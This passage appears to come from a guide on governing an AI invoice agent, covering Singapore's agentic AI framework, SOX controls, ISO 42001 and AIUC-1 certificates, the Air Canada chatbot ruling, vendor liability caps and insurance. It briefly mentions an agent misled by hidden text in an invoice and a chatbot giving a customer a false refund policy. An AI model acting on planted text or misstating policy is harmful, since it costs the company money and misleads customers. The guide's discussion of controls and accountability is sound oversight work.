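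Singapore launched a framework specifically for AI agents on January 22, 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises its four steps: assess risks and limit the agent's powers, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train users. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework also covers agents bought from a vendor, so the lead's company would fall within its scope if it operated in Singapore.

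The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In February 2026 it started an initiative on standards for agents, covering their security and how they identify themselves to other systems. Such standards could eventually make it easier to give the invoice agent its own account with limited access. NIST doesn't certify agents, so a vendor that says its product "aligns with NIST" is reporting its own assessment.

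### Internal control over financial reporting

At an American listed company, managers also cover the invoice agent in their yearly assessment of controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion on the controls. The most serious finding is a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error large enough to matter to investors.

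One $4,800 repair in the wrong account is far too small to affect an auditor's opinion. An agent that codes every repair as equipment for a year could create an error large enough to affect it, so the auditor will ask which control would have caught the problem. A column of approvals is poor evidence because it doesn't show whether the reviewer opened the equipment register. Better evidence is how many planted errors the reviewer caught and what a colleague found when rechecking the work. Even a clean opinion covers the company's controls and accounts as a whole, so the agent can still be making many small mistakes.

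### Certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. To get a certificate, the organisation must show an outside auditor that it assesses its AI risks and their effects on people, audits itself, has its managers review the results and corrects what goes wrong. The standard sets no maximum error rate for any task.

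AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to a product test. It was created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for agents. Certification combines a review of the vendor's controls with technical tests for problems such as leaked data, invented answers and vulnerability to attack. The company has an incentive to find faults that would lead to insurance claims, but it also earns more when more vendors get certified.

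If the vendor of the lead's software has both certificates, that is a good reason to choose it over a vendor with neither, because they cover things the lead cannot inspect. But the lead wrote the agent's instructions, connected it to the company's mailbox and had it process invoices from suppliers who send credit notes. An ISO audit would not run those invoices through the agent, and the AIUC-1 tests would have used a different setup, so neither would have revealed that the agent paid for the packaging twice in 30% of runs. The lead should ask the vendor which product and version each certificate covers, what failed during the tests, and what has changed since.

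### Who answers to the customer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the ticket was issued. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt.

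In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether a page or a chatbot supplied it, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one against the other. It understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but any company would find it hard to avoid the same reasoning. If the invoice agent emailed a supplier to accept a higher price, the company would struggle to blame the software, which is a good reason to keep the agent's emails as drafts.

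Vendors can sometimes be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when employers used it. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. In May 2025 it let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a collective action. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither found Workday liable or released the employers from their own duties.

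### Vendor contracts and insurance

The contract between the company and its vendor usually determines which of them pays for a loss. Microsoft's terms put responsibility on the customer, and many software contracts cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees from the previous 12 months. If the lead's company pays $500 a month, such a cap would limit its claim to $6,000, while the agent can schedule $100,000 of payments in a day. A small customer can rarely negotiate the cap, but it can take the cap into account when setting the agent's daily payment limit.

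Insurance may not cover the difference. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker, found that standard policies leave large gaps and that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The growth started from a very low number, since hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

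Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. Some of these policies pay when a system's performance falls below an agreed level, so to make a claim the company needs test results from before the loss. Crime insurance that covers payments made because a criminal deceived an employee may not cover payments made because hidden text misled an agent. The controller should ask the broker for a written answer on that exact case.

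### The reviewer who absorbs the blame

The sign-off names people as responsible for the agent, and critics of human oversight see a danger in that. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little power to control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A clerk who approves 200 invoices a month could easily become one. When a payment turns out to be wrong, the clerk's name is on the approval, the vendor has disclaimed responsibility in its contract, and the managers can say that a person was in charge.

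The objection is right about many current arrangements, but companies should still name people responsible for an agent, because an agent with no owner has nobody to stop or repair it. It is better to limit each person's responsibility to what they could see and change. The clerk is responsible for opening the delivery note and the equipment register, the lead for the instructions, the colleague in IT for the agent's permissions, and the controller for releasing the agent on the evidence available. The company is responsible to suppliers and customers for all of it.

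After an error, the controller can ask whether a competent reviewer with the same screen and four minutes would have caught it. The planted errors help to answer this. If reviewers caught two-thirds of them, the company knew when it signed that a third would get through, and the controller accepted the risk of missing errors of the usual kind. A reviewer who approved 50 invoices in five minutes may be at fault, though the controller should first find out who set the workload. No clerk is to blame for an error among the 500 invoices that nobody reviewed, and the controller should record that in the sign-off before the first of them goes out.
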